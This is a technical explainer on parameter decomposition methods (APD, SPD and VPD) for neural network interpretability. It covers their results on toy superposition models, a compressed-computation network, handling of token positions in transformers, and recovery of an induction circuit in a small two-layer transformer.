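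Here $P_{c,:,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) compares lengths. If $c^*(j)$ is the component with the best match for column $j$, then

$$\text{ML2R}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\|P_{c^*(j),:,j}\|}{\|W_{:,j}\|}.$$

For example, if the target's column is (-0.5, 0.87) and the component's is (-0.45, 0.78), the cosine is 1 but the length ratio is 0.9. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both.

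| Toy model | Method | MMCS | ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's components point in nearly the right directions, since cosines of 0.998 and 0.996 correspond to angles of about 4 and 5 degrees. But the components are 6 to 11 percent too short, while SPD's are within about 1 percent of the correct length.

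The scores can't detect a component that contains too much. They compare column $j$ of a component with column $j$ of $W$ and ignore the component's other columns, so $W$ itself, used as a single component, would get a perfect 1 on both. SPD mostly avoids this problem because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, whose columns are all parallel, so a subcomponent could match two columns of $W$ only if those columns were parallel too. APD's components can have a higher rank, so we also have to look at the components themselves. In the plots for the five-feature network, each one corresponds to a single feature. SPD started with 20 subcomponents on this network and ended with five that each match one column, plus 15 of negligible size.

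To get this result with APD on the five-feature network, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the target model, a change that didn't help in other settings. They describe training on this network as very brittle and attribute this to the strong interference between five features in a plane. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, SPD gave the same result with different random seeds and needed less tuning.

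### Why APD's components are too short

The short components are a case of shrinkage, which also affects sparse autoencoders. A penalty on size produces it. Suppose a component should have strength 1, a strength of $s$ gives an error of $(1-s)^2$, and the penalty is $0.2s$. The total is lowest at $s=0.9$, because near full strength a small reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. APD's simplicity loss shrinks components in the same way.

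The components still have to sum to $W$, so the other components make up the missing length, which is about 11 percent of each column in the five-feature network. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference adds to the problem, because the target's output contains some noise from overlapping features, and the selected components can only reproduce that noise by including a little of the other columns.

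SPD doesn't penalize the size of the weights, which would explain why its ratios are so close to 1. But the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

### An identity matrix in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues built a harder version of the same model by placing an identity matrix $I$ between the two multiplications, so the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I W x+b)$. They did this to test the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting when a layer performs a single linear map.

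The five-feature network should decompose into seven subcomponents, five for the columns of $W$ and two for the rank-two identity matrix. SPD found exactly these seven, and the remaining subcomponents were negligible. In the network with 40 features and 10 dimensions, SPD split the identity matrix into 10 pieces. The scores for $W$ were high in both networks, with an MMCS of 1.000 in each and ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed on this model.

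The reconstruction losses should keep SPD from splitting into five pieces, one for each feature, rather than stopping at two. Five pieces would reduce the importance loss, since an input with one feature would then need only one piece instead of two. But the piece for feature 1 would have to be unaffected by features 2 to 5, and no direction in a plane is perpendicular to all four of those features' directions. The piece would therefore contribute to the output for at least one of them, and masking it at random would change that output.

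This is the most convincing SPD result because the researchers knew what the inserted matrix did without relying on the method's own aims. It is still a narrow test of feature splitting, since the layer is linear and has at most 10 dimensions, and every input uses all of it. The result does not show whether SPD also leaves a nonlinear mechanism whole when only some inputs use it.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

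The next toy model has to compute more functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It takes 100 numbers between -1 and 1, each of which is zero 99 percent of the time, and for each input $x_i$ it should return

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i).$$

A fixed random matrix $W_E$ maps each input to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP layer reads from the stream through $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a ReLU in each of its 50 neurons and writes back through $W_{\text{out}}$. The transpose of $W_E$ then maps the stream to 100 outputs. The stream carries $x_i$ to the output, so the MLP only has to add the ReLU part. Only $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are trained and decomposed.

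The trained network handles all 100 inputs in about the same way, each through several neurons, instead of using the simple solution of giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. It handles none of the inputs perfectly. For example, when input 42 is set to 1, output 42 is about 1.6 instead of 2. The researchers therefore expected one mechanism for each of the 100 functions, with each mechanism spread over many neurons and every neuron serving many functions.

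To check this, they calculate how much each neuron contributes to each function. For function $i$, they multiply how strongly the neuron reads from input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$:

$$\text{contribution}_i=(W_{U,i}\,W_{\text{out}})\odot(W_{\text{in}}\,W_{E,i})$$

Here $W_{E,i}$ is the direction of input $i$, $W_{U,i}$ reads output $i$ from the stream, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of 50 numbers entry by entry. A neuron that reads input $i$ with weight 0.5 and writes to output $i$ with weight 0.6 contributes 0.3. A good component for function $i$ should use the same neurons as the whole network, in similar proportions. The match needn't be perfect, because the whole network's numbers also include interference from other functions.

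Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some stop being used during training. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used the same neurons as the target model. The components again showed shrinkage, much of it because setting $k$ to 1.28 left room for extra components to be active. Some components also carried part of a second function.

SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and their contributions match the target's more closely than APD's do. When only one input is present, at a strength of 0.75, only its own subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ has a high causal importance. Bushnaq and colleagues started SPD with 100 subcomponents per matrix in this experiment, so it couldn't have found more, and the count of 100 is only limited evidence. In the deeper versions below they started with 400 or 500, and the extra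 subcomponents didn't lead to extra mechanisms.

### Deleting half the components

Braun and colleagues tested whether the components work independently, which matching the target's neurons doesn't show. They deleted half the components at random and ran the network on the rest, always keeping the components for the inputs that were present in one set of runs and always deleting them in the other. If the components are separate mechanisms, the deletions should do little harm in the first set and a lot in the second.

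This is roughly what happened. When input 42 was set to 1, the output kept its overall shape across 10,000 random deletions as long as component 42 was not deleted. On inputs drawn from the training data, deleting unrelated components didn't raise the error much, but deleting the relevant ones raised it a lot.

In both sets of runs, though, the errors fell into two clusters because some components partly serve a second function. Deleting such a component looks harmless judging by its main function alone, but it damages the output whenever the input for the second function is present. Keeping it makes the loss of another component less harmful than it should be.

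The test is useful because it checks combinations of deletions, which APD training does not include. It covers only complete deletions of half the components, so it provides less evidence about partial deletions.

### The dispute over the output matrix

APD and SPD give matching results for $W_{\text{in}}$ but not for $W_{\text{out}}$, which carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD divided $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function. SPD divided it into 50 rank-one subcomponents, and many of them were important even for an input with a single feature. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix.

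The SPD researchers write that they were originally unsure whether each function has its own mechanism for writing its result, or whether $W_{\text{out}}$ is one mechanism that writes out whatever the neurons contain, much like the identity matrix in the previous model. The APD paper had claimed the first. Five months later, several of the same researchers concluded that the second was right and that APD had gone wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen. They argue that SPD reproduces the target's computation more cleanly, with less shrinkage and without components that partly serve a second function, and that its answer seems to fit a then-unpublished mathematical theory of such networks.

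The architecture also gives a reason to prefer SPD's answer. $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from a space of 1,000 dimensions, where 100 random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. A piece that reads input 7 therefore barely responds to input 42, and can be removed when only input 42 is present. $W_{\text{out}}$ reads from just 50 neurons. The 100 functions produce 100 activity patterns in those neurons, and at most 50 of these could be perpendicular to each other. A piece of $W_{\text{out}}$ made for function 7 would thus also respond to function 42. Deleting that piece would change the output, because no ReLU follows $W_{\text{out}}$ that could remove the difference.

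The importance loss on its own is much lower for APD's answer. For an input with one feature, 100 separate parts would need one active piece, while the undivided matrix needs 50. Bushnaq and colleagues set the weight of this loss, $\beta_3$, to 0.00001, so leaving the matrix undivided makes the loss about 0.0005 higher per input. SPD should therefore keep the matrix whole only if splitting it would add more than that to the reconstruction losses.

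When $\beta_3$ was too high, SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into approximately one subcomponent for each feature, much as APD had done. Many of these subcomponents also had small causal importances for other features, and the reconstruction losses were high. SPD found 100 subcomponents for $W_{\text{in}}$ and 50 for $W_{\text{out}}$ only at intermediate values of $\beta_3$. SPD can therefore produce either answer, and the number of parts depends partly on how much error one accepts. The reason to prefer the undivided $W_{\text{out}}$ is that splitting it by feature led to poor reconstruction.

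This episode weakens APD's result more than SPD's. The APD paper reported that APD had identified the ground truth in this model up to a small error, but its authors no longer believe that for half of the decomposed weights. The "known" mechanism was a hypothesis that APD's own output had helped to support. SPD's answer has better support because it disagreed with the published answer and the reconstruction losses give a reason to prefer it. That support would be stronger if someone had worked out the role of $W_{\text{out}}$ without using either method.

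### What the fifty neurons compute

This network also may not compute 100 functions at all. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the network's good performance comes from a side effect of the random embedding (*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*).

The 100 directions in the residual stream are almost perpendicular, but not quite. If inputs 7 and 42 overlap by 0.03, the stream adds $0.03\,x_7$ to output 42. The correct answer contains no such term, so the MLP has to cancel it. In effect, the MLP's task is

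$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs together. Nobody had intended this second term.

The matrix $M$ lets the network beat the simple solution, in which 50 neurons compute 50 functions exactly and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the simple solution's squared error is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$, which averages 1/6 for $x$ between -1 and 1. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with about 0.06 for the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage grew and shrank with the size of $M$ and vanished without it, which weakens the evidence that the network had found a way to compute more functions than it has neurons. The directions that the neurons use also lie mostly in the subspace for the 50 largest eigenvalues of $M$, which contains the directions that $M$ amplifies most. Weights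 calculated from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of the losses but didn't fully match the trained network.

Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the network isn't a suitable toy model of computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues had already suspected that their network might depend less on sparse inputs than theories of superposition predict, which is why they chose the name "compressed computation", but their experiments couldn't settle the question.

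The comparison of neuron contributions still holds, because it compares the components with the network's actual weights and doesn't depend on why the network has those weights. SPD also did split a matrix of rank at most 50 into 100 pieces that different inputs use. But the result no longer supports the claim that these methods can separate functions that a network computes in superposition, which was the reason for building the model. The expected answer is also less certain than it seemed, because each piece may help cancel the mixing as well as compute its own ReLU, and there is still no full account of how the network works.

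### Two and three layers

To test whether APD can find mechanisms that span several layers, Braun and colleagues kept the same task but split the 50 neurons evenly between two MLP layers. APD correctly found components that use neurons in both layers, but it made more mistakes than with one layer, and more of its components served two functions. Restricting each component to rank one within each layer almost completely solved this problem, so some of SPD's advantage may come simply from using rank-one pieces.

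SPD split the two input matrices into pieces for the same 100 functions, and each function had a piece in both layers. The 50 subcomponents of the two output matrices were all important on every input, so Bushnaq and colleagues count them as one component of rank 50 that spans both layers. They then tested a three-layer version with 102 functions and 51 neurons, 17 per layer. APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. SPD found the same structure as before, with 102 components for the input matrices and one component of rank 51 for the output matrices.

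These results are less secure than the ones for superposition. They depended on the random seed, possibly because some starting points are unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were also systematically a little larger than the target's, which didn't happen with one or three layers. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect the training settings. The task and the random embedding are the same as before, so the doubts about what the one-layer network computes probably apply here too.

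The researchers also joined the subcomponents across layers themselves, which was easy with about 100 inputs that they could switch on one at a time. The experiment shows that SPD finds the right subcomponents in each layer, but it doesn't test whether a procedure without access to the answer would join them correctly.

### The network built by hand

In one toy model the ground truth isn't in doubt at all. Braun and colleagues wrote the weights of a two-layer network that computes four functions of the form

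$$F_i(x)=a_i\cos(b_ix+c_i)+d_i\sin(e_ix+f_i)+g_i,$$

with randomly chosen coefficients. The input is a number $x$ between 0 and 5 together with four control bits, each of which is on 5 percent of the time. The network adds up the functions whose bits are on. It approximates each function by a series of straight segments, using 10 neurons that usually lie in both layers. No neuron serves more than one function, so the right decomposition simply sorts the weights into four groups.

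APD did worse here than on the trained networks, although this ought to be easier than separating functions that share neurons. Small changes to the training settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the decomposition in the paper from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions. Even in this run, some components contain weights that don't exist in the target network, and two of them lack output weights in one layer, which ended up in other components instead.

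The network still computed the four functions almost perfectly when it ran on only the selected components. So a decomposition can closely match the network's output with few active components and still have weights in the wrong places. This error would have been hard to notice in a network whose weights nobody had written by hand.

Braun and colleagues suggest that APD may have failed because hand-set weights are harder for it to decompose than trained ones, or because its simplicity loss penalises a component too heavily for having only a few weights in a layer. The first problem would matter little for real networks, but the second would matter more, because real mechanisms may well span several layers. The SPD paper includes no results for this network, so we can't tell whether the newer method solves the problem.

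### Tuning with the answer at hand

In all these tests the researchers could see when a decomposition was wrong and adjust the settings. APD often needed extensive tuning, and the values that worked weren't always the ones you would expect from the data. For example, a natural choice for $k$ is the average number of features in an input. That is 2 for the superposition model with 40 features, but Braun and colleagues used 1. These successes show that APD can find the right components at some settings, but not that someone who didn't know the answer would have chosen those settings.

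The same reservation applies to SPD, but less strongly. Its settings also varied, with $\beta_3$ at 0.003 for the smallest superposition model, 0.0001 for the 40-feature one and 0.000005 for the three-layer network. Unlike with APD, researchers can detect some poor settings without knowing the mechanisms. For example, when $\beta_3$ is too high, causal importances are low and reconstruction is poor.

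Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking whether SPD recovers a known mechanism in a language model. This could be an inserted identity matrix, which SPD should recover as a single high-rank component. It could also be the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and should have one mechanism for each token in the vocabulary.

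## How are components handled when the same weights act at every token position?

SPD gives each subcomponent one causal importance per input. The transformer versions of the method use the same subcomponents throughout the text but give each one a separate causal importance at every token position.

### One mask for each subcomponent at each position

Let $a_t$ be the activation vector that enters a weight matrix $W$ at position $t$. The target model computes $Wa_t$, and the masked model replaces this with

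$$y_t=\sum_c m_{c,t}\,(v_c\cdot a_t)\,u_c,\qquad m_{c,t}=g_{c,t}+(1-g_{c,t})\,r_{c,t}.$$

The vectors $u_c$ and $v_c$ are the same at every position $t$, because the target model uses the same weights at each one. Only the masks vary, with a separate random draw for each $r_{c,t}$, so the masked model in effect multiplies by a different matrix at each token. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also make a separate choice at each position of which matrices to mask, so the fifth token may pass through a masked query matrix and the sixth through the original one. Their decomposition starts with 38,912 subcomponents, so a text of 512 tokens needs almost 20 million masks.

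The masked model should match the target's output at every position. For a language model, this output is a list of probabilities for the next token, and the difference between two such lists is usually measured by the KL divergence. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a mask at position $t$ can change only the outputs at $t$ and later. The causal importance at $t$ therefore measures how much of the subcomponent must remain there to preserve all the predictions from $t$ onwards. The comparison can also be limited to fewer outputs. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith compared only the last output on a toy task because only the last token had to be predicted.

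Suppose the three-feature matrix, split into its columns, acts on a text of four tokens that carry features 1, 2, 1 and 3. The causal importances are:

| Subcomponent | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Used anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Column 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Column 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Number in use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

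Counted once for the whole text, all three subcomponents are in use, but each token uses only one.

The way of counting also affects which decomposition looks best. If we split the matrix into its two rows instead, feature 1 uses one row and features 2 and 3 use both. The rows use fewer subcomponents than the columns when we count once per text (two against three), but more when we count at each position (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 against 4). A method that counted per text would therefore select the wrong pieces in this example.

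The difference is much larger in a trained model. The VPD language model uses an average of 205 subcomponents at each position, out of the roughly 10,000 that remain in use after training (about 2 percent). A subcomponent that matters at only one position in a thousand, scattered at random, would still turn up in about 40 percent of 512-token texts.

### Why both banks get the same score

SPD's original importance function is poorly suited to this setting because its only input is the subcomponent's own reading, $v_c\cdot a_t$, at one position. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggested also using the readings of other subcomponents or information from other layers. The networks they studied took a single vector per input, but in a transformer the function also needs information from other positions.

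Christensen and Riggs Smith illustrate the problem with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But if the model doesn't add position information to the vectors themselves, both occurrences enter the first layer as the same vector, so they give the same reading and get the same causal importance. A function that takes the whole vector as input instead of one reading would also give them the same importance.

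This matters most for the value matrix, because a value affects the output only to the extent that some token attends to it. Suppose that at "manager" an attention head gives the first "bank" a weight of 0.05 and the second a weight of 0.6, and that a value subcomponent contributes a strength of 1 at both. Applying a mask of 0.4 to the subcomponent at the first "bank" changes the head's result by 0.03, while the same mask at the second changes it by 0.36. The best causal importances may well be 0 at the first and 1 at the second. A function that gives both positions the same score must either keep the subcomponent unnecessarily at the first or damage the output by removing it at the second.

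In deeper layers the two vectors differ, because attention has already mixed in information from some of the preceding words. But the vector at "bank" still doesn't depend on the words after it. If two texts are identical up to and including "bank", the vector there is the same whether the next word is "manager" or "closed". So no function of that vector alone, however large, can determine whether a later token will attend to "bank".

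### Adding attention to the small networks

Christensen and Riggs Smith solve this by placing a small attention network in front of the functions that predict causal importance. It has one layer and one head, and lets each position collect information from the others:

$$g_{c,t}=\sigma_H\big(\gamma_c(\bar x_t)\big),\qquad \bar x_t=\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{q_tK^\top+b_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V\Big)\oplus x_t$$

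Here $x_t$ is the activation vector entering the matrix at position $t$, and $q_t$ is a query computed from it. The matrices $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. These queries, keys and values belong to the importance function, not the target model. The operator $\oplus$ concatenates two vectors, $\gamma_c$ is the small network for subcomponent $c$, and $\sigma_H$ is the same clipping function as in SPD.

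The term $b_t$ contains learned numbers that raise or lower the attention scores depending on the distance between two positions. The function also adds a learned vector for each absolute position to $x_t$, once before computing the values and again before joining $x_t$ to the result, so that the small networks can use each token's position in the text.

The two occurrences of "bank" show why distance matters. They have identical queries and keys, so without $b_t$ both would receive the same mixture of values. Counting the comma as a token, "manager" comes one place after the second "bank" and four places after the first. If $b_t$ strongly favours the next position, the second "bank" receives the value of "manager" and the first receives that of the comma. The small networks can then give the two occurrences different scores. Absolute position alone would show that one "bank" is fifth and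 the other eighth, but not which word follows each.

This is slower because every position must be compared with every other, which takes 4,096 comparisons for 64 tokens and about a million for 1,024. Christensen and Riggs Smith measured how many training steps per second each version completed on their toy task. They also tried FlexAttention, a tool that generates faster attention code.

| Input to the small networks | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens |
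|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Whole vector | 13 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Attention, ordinary code | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention, FlexAttention | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The last column isn't comparable with the others because memory limits required a batch of 4 texts instead of 64. At 1,024 tokens, the faster attention code ran at about two thirds the speed of the original function. The target model had only two layers and vectors of 16 numbers, so these figures are a poor guide to the speed for a large model.

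It is also unclear how much the attention network improves the decomposition. Christensen and Riggs Smith compare the versions for speed but not for quality. They used attention for the toy task, but for GPT-2-small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, they used the version that takes as input only the whole vector at one position. GPT-2 adds position information to its vectors at the start, so the vectors for two occurrences of a word differ at least slightly, but they still contain nothing about later words.

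### One function for the whole network

The VPD paper replaces the separate small networks with a single large one that predicts every causal importance at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and record the vector entering each of the 24 weight matrices at every position.
2. Rescale each vector to a standard size and join the 24 vectors at each position end to end, which gives 27,648 numbers per position.
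3. Map these to 2,048 numbers and pass them through eight transformer layers.
4. Map the result at each position to 38,912 numbers, one for each subcomponent, and clip them to lie between 0 and 1.

The second step gives the function information about all layers at once, so it can learn to predict when a later layer will suppress a subcomponent's effect.

The third step shares information between positions. Unlike the target model's attention, the attention in these eight layers runs in both directions, so the prediction for "bank" can depend on "manager". This is possible because the function runs after the target has processed the whole text. A subcomponent's causal importance at a token therefore depends on the complete text, including the words after that token. If the text continues, a subcomponent at an early token may become important because a new word attends to that token.

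The function uses rotary position encodings, which make its attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. This gives it the kind of information that Christensen and Riggs Smith supplied through $b_t$.

As a rule of thumb, Bushnaq and colleagues make the importance function between half and twice as deep as the target. They also make it wider than the target, because it has to hold information from all the target's layers. They haven't studied the depth as closely as some other settings, and they expect larger targets to need larger functions. For their model, the dimensions they report imply an importance function with about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the 28 million they decompose.

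Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues call this architecture relatively simple for the task and suspect that a better design would predict more accurately. They would also like it to do more than sort subcomponents largely into important and unimportant. Some subcomponents affect the output a little and others a lot, so a researcher who accepts more error can remove more of them. They suggest training a function to predict the level of accepted error at which each subcomponent should be removed. One decomposition could then provide both a short, rough account of the model's computation on a text and a longer, more accurate one.

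### Keys, queries and uniform attention

Attention raises further difficulties because a head compares vectors from two different positions. Many language models, including the one in the VPD paper, use rotary position encodings (RoPE). After the query and key matrices produce the queries and keys, RoPE rotates each one by an angle that depends on its position. The comparison then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

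If we write out the score in terms of subcomponents, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, and add the masks, the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $t'$ is, up to a constant,

$$s_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}m_{c,t}\,m_{c',t'}\,(v_c\cdot a_t)\,\big(u_c^\top R_{t-t'}\,u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot a_{t'}).$$

Here $c$ runs over the subcomponents of the query matrix and $c'$ over those of the key matrix, with each $u$ restricted to the part for the given head. $R_{t-t'}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. It has no trained weights to decompose, but it affects how much each subcomponent matters.

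For example, suppose that the query and key subcomponents both write to the same direction in a plane, and that the encoding rotates vectors in that plane by 60 degrees per token. At full strength, their contribution to the attention score is 1 when the two positions coincide, 0.5 one token apart, -0.5 two tokens apart and -1 three tokens apart. A key subcomponent with a single reading can therefore raise the score for one query token and lower it for another. SPD's original function would not detect this difference at all, because it uses the reading from before the rotation. Christensen and Riggs Smith point out that the problem is less severe with encodings that a model adds to its vectors before the query and key matrices act, because the readings then differ slightly with position.

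The formula also shows that a mask on a query at position $t$ affects only the scores for that position, while a mask on a key affects the scores of every later token that attends to it. A key's causal importance therefore depends on all of those tokens.

Removing all of a head's query or key subcomponents makes every attention score zero, so the softmax gives every visible position the same weight. With five visible positions, each gets 0.2, and the head returns the average of the five values. So if none of a head's query and key subcomponents are important at some position, we can conclude only that uniform attention would do as well there. The head may still contribute that average unless the corresponding parts of the value or output matrix are also unimportant. This is why Christensen and Riggs Smith chose not to compare the sparsity of their decompositions with that of pruning methods,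 which remove parts of a network to make it smaller.

A similar effect makes keys harder to remove than values. If no token attends to a position, removing the value there changes nothing, but the key may be keeping the attention weight low. Suppose a query scores one position at 0 and another at -3, so that their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. Removing the key at the second position raises its score to 0, and both weights become 0.5. The key subcomponent that produces the -3 is therefore important at the second position, even though that position gets little attention.

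Separate importances for each position also make it harder to group subcomponents into larger components. VPD's grouping method merges subcomponents that tend to be important at the same position. But a query and a key that work together usually do so from different positions, and in some mechanisms they may never be important at the same one. If two such subcomponents are each important at 100 positions without overlapping, and each contribution takes 8 bits as in the earlier example, merging them would add 1,600 bits and save none, so the method would never merge them, however closely they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues list this as a limitation.

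### Could the importance function do the computation itself?

An importance function with 540 million weights that takes input from every layer of the target raises the earlier concern about powerful encoders again. Goodfire, where several of the SPD and VPD researchers work, compares SPD to distilling a model into a very fine-grained mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, a router selects which of many small networks process each token. If the importance function acts as a router, it might perform much of the target's computation itself. It could infer from the activations which output the target is about to produce, then pick whichever pieces yield that output.

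In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the unrelated expert networks from earlier. It has one made-up component for every training text, plus a leftover that makes the sum match the target's weights. The importance function would only have to recognise the text and select its component. This would be a lookup table and would fail on new texts.

Their answer is again mechanistic faithfulness, which is just as demanding when the importance function is powerful, because the function sets only the lowest value each mask can take. The function can allow a component to be removed, but can't ensure that it is.

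Suppose the target's output for some text is 2. Component A is made for this text and contributes 2, component B is made for another text but contributes 7 here as well, and the leftover contributes -7, so the three add up to the correct output. If the importance function marks only A as important and the masks remove B and the leftover completely, the output is still 2. But with random masks of 0.4 on B and 0.7 on the leftover, it becomes 2 + 2.8 - 4.9 = -0.1. B can be randomly masked without changing the output only if it has no effect on this text. That depends on B's weights and the activations, so the importance function cannot make it true.

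The argument is convincing, but it depends on the training losses. Christensen and Riggs Smith trained with both random masks and masks exactly equal to the causal importances. They included the fixed masks to help training converge, because random masks give a noisy signal. With the fixed masks, the importance function can switch components off, though the random masks should limit this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid training on fixed masks.

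The protection also depends on having enough data. When Christensen and Riggs Smith decomposed GPT-2-small on just two sentences, training often added new computation to parts of the network that those sentences didn't use. For instance, it could keep a few extra subcomponents in the last layer that produced the right word directly, and then mark almost everything in earlier layers as unimportant. On a larger dataset, such subcomponents would disturb the output for other texts and raise the loss. They responded by masking only a random subset of layers at a time, so that a shortcut would also have to work when other layers were unmasked.

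Even if the importance function does none of the target's computation, it still contains information that the subcomponents lack, namely when each one matters. Researchers can check its predictions by applying masks and comparing the outputs, but to get a prediction for a new text they have to run the function. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use a second measure, which they call the subcomponent activation:

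$$\|u_c\|\,(v_c\cdot a_t)$$

A subcomponent's activation measures how strongly it responds at a token position, and is computed directly from the weights and the target model's activations. It can be large where the subcomponent's causal importance is zero, for example when a later layer suppresses its effect. Because of superposition, more subcomponents are expected to respond at any position than matter for the output.

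## Can the method recover a known circuit in a small transformer?

The toy models with known mechanisms described so far each take a single vector as input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* adds one that takes a sequence. Christensen and Riggs Smith trained a small transformer on induction, the task of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Researchers already had a good idea of how transformers do this, so there was an expected circuit (a set of connected steps inside the network) to compare with SPD's result.

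### Why the task takes two steps

Each text has 64 tokens. Of these, 62 are random draws from a vocabulary of 128, and the other two are copies of a marker that appears nowhere else in the text. One copy is at a random position and the other is at the end. The model has to predict the token that follows the first copy. For example, in the shorter text "d s k b f s", s is the marker and the answer is k.

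The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers, and its vectors have 16 dimensions. It uses the Shortformer scheme, which adds position vectors to the inputs of the query and key matrices but not the value matrices.

A single layer couldn't solve this task. The final marker could attend to the first marker, but the vector there contains no information about the next token. It couldn't pick out k either, because before the first attention layer the vector at k doesn't depend on the token before it. One layer has to add to the vector at k the information that a marker came just before, and only a later layer can use that information. Two layers are enough, since *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers can implement a basic induction head.

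In the example, the expected circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the query matrix turns the position of k (the third) into a query. The key matrix gives the first marker, at the second position, a key that matches queries from one place later, so k attends almost entirely to the marker. The value matrix passes on the marker's identity, and the head adds it to the vector at k. That vector now contains both k and a signal that a marker came just before.
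2. In the second layer, the query matrix gives the final marker a query that matches this signal, and the key matrix turns the signal at k into a matching key. The final marker therefore attends to k. The value matrix passes on k's identity, and the model outputs k.

Two layers could conceivably solve the task in other ways. For example, the first layer could copy the first marker's position to the final marker, and the second could attend to the token right after the first marker. That would be difficult in this model because the value matrices don't receive the position vectors, so the expected circuit is a safer guess here than in many transformers.

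### One subcomponent in five of the six matrices

Christensen and Riggs Smith decomposed the query, key and value matrices of both layers, using the attention-based importance function described in the previous section. They gave SPD 100 subcomponents per matrix, although a matrix that takes 16 numbers as input can't have a rank above 16. This table shows how many subcomponents were active on average at each kind of position, and how many different ones were active across all texts:

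| Matrix | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Random other position | Different ones used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Key, layer 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Value, layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Query, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key, layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, layer 2 | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Every matrix has active subcomponents where the expected circuit needs them, and five of the six have just one. The only notable activity elsewhere is in the first layer's key matrix, where an average of 0.183 means the key subcomponent is active at about 11 of a text's 61 other positions. This may be the effect described in the previous section, where a key has to stay in place to keep attention away from its position.

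Christensen and Riggs Smith also tested the first step directly. When they left out the position vector before computing the query at the token after the marker, that token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.0941, even though the marker's key kept its position information. Uniform attention would average about 0.06 if the first marker were equally likely to be at any position. So the first head depends on position, as expected.

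It is less obvious how a token can attend to its predecessor with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The score between two positions is then one query number times one key number. If the key numbers rose steadily through the text, a token with a positive query number would always score itself above its predecessor. Keys that alternate in sign and grow in size would work if the queries also alternated in sign. Suppose the keys at positions 1 to 4 are -1, 2, -3 and 4. A query of 1 at position 3 gives scores of -1, 2 and -3, so position 2 wins. A query of -1 at position 4 gives 1, -2, 3 and -4, so position 3 wins. The trained model may use another method, such as giving the marker a stronger key than other tokens. Plotting the query and key numbers against position would show which method it uses and check the circuit in more detail than the table of active positions does.

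### Eleven subcomponents for copying a token

The second layer's value matrix is the exception. It has 11 subcomponents, about five of which are active at the copied token. Christensen and Riggs Smith believe this is because the final position must receive enough information to tell 128 possible tokens apart. A single subcomponent could distinguish tokens only by their position along one line. Even in a plane, 128 evenly spaced directions would be less than 3 degrees apart, and the model would need very long vectors to separate neighbours reliably.

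This explains why the matrix needs more than one subcomponent, but not why it needs 11 or why only about half of them are active at a time. When SPD decomposed the identity matrix in the earlier superposition model, it found two subcomponents that were both needed on every input, as one would expect of a single copying mechanism. In the transformer, different tokens seem to use different sets of subcomponents. There are 462 ways to choose five subcomponents out of 11, more than enough to give each of the 128 tokens its own set.

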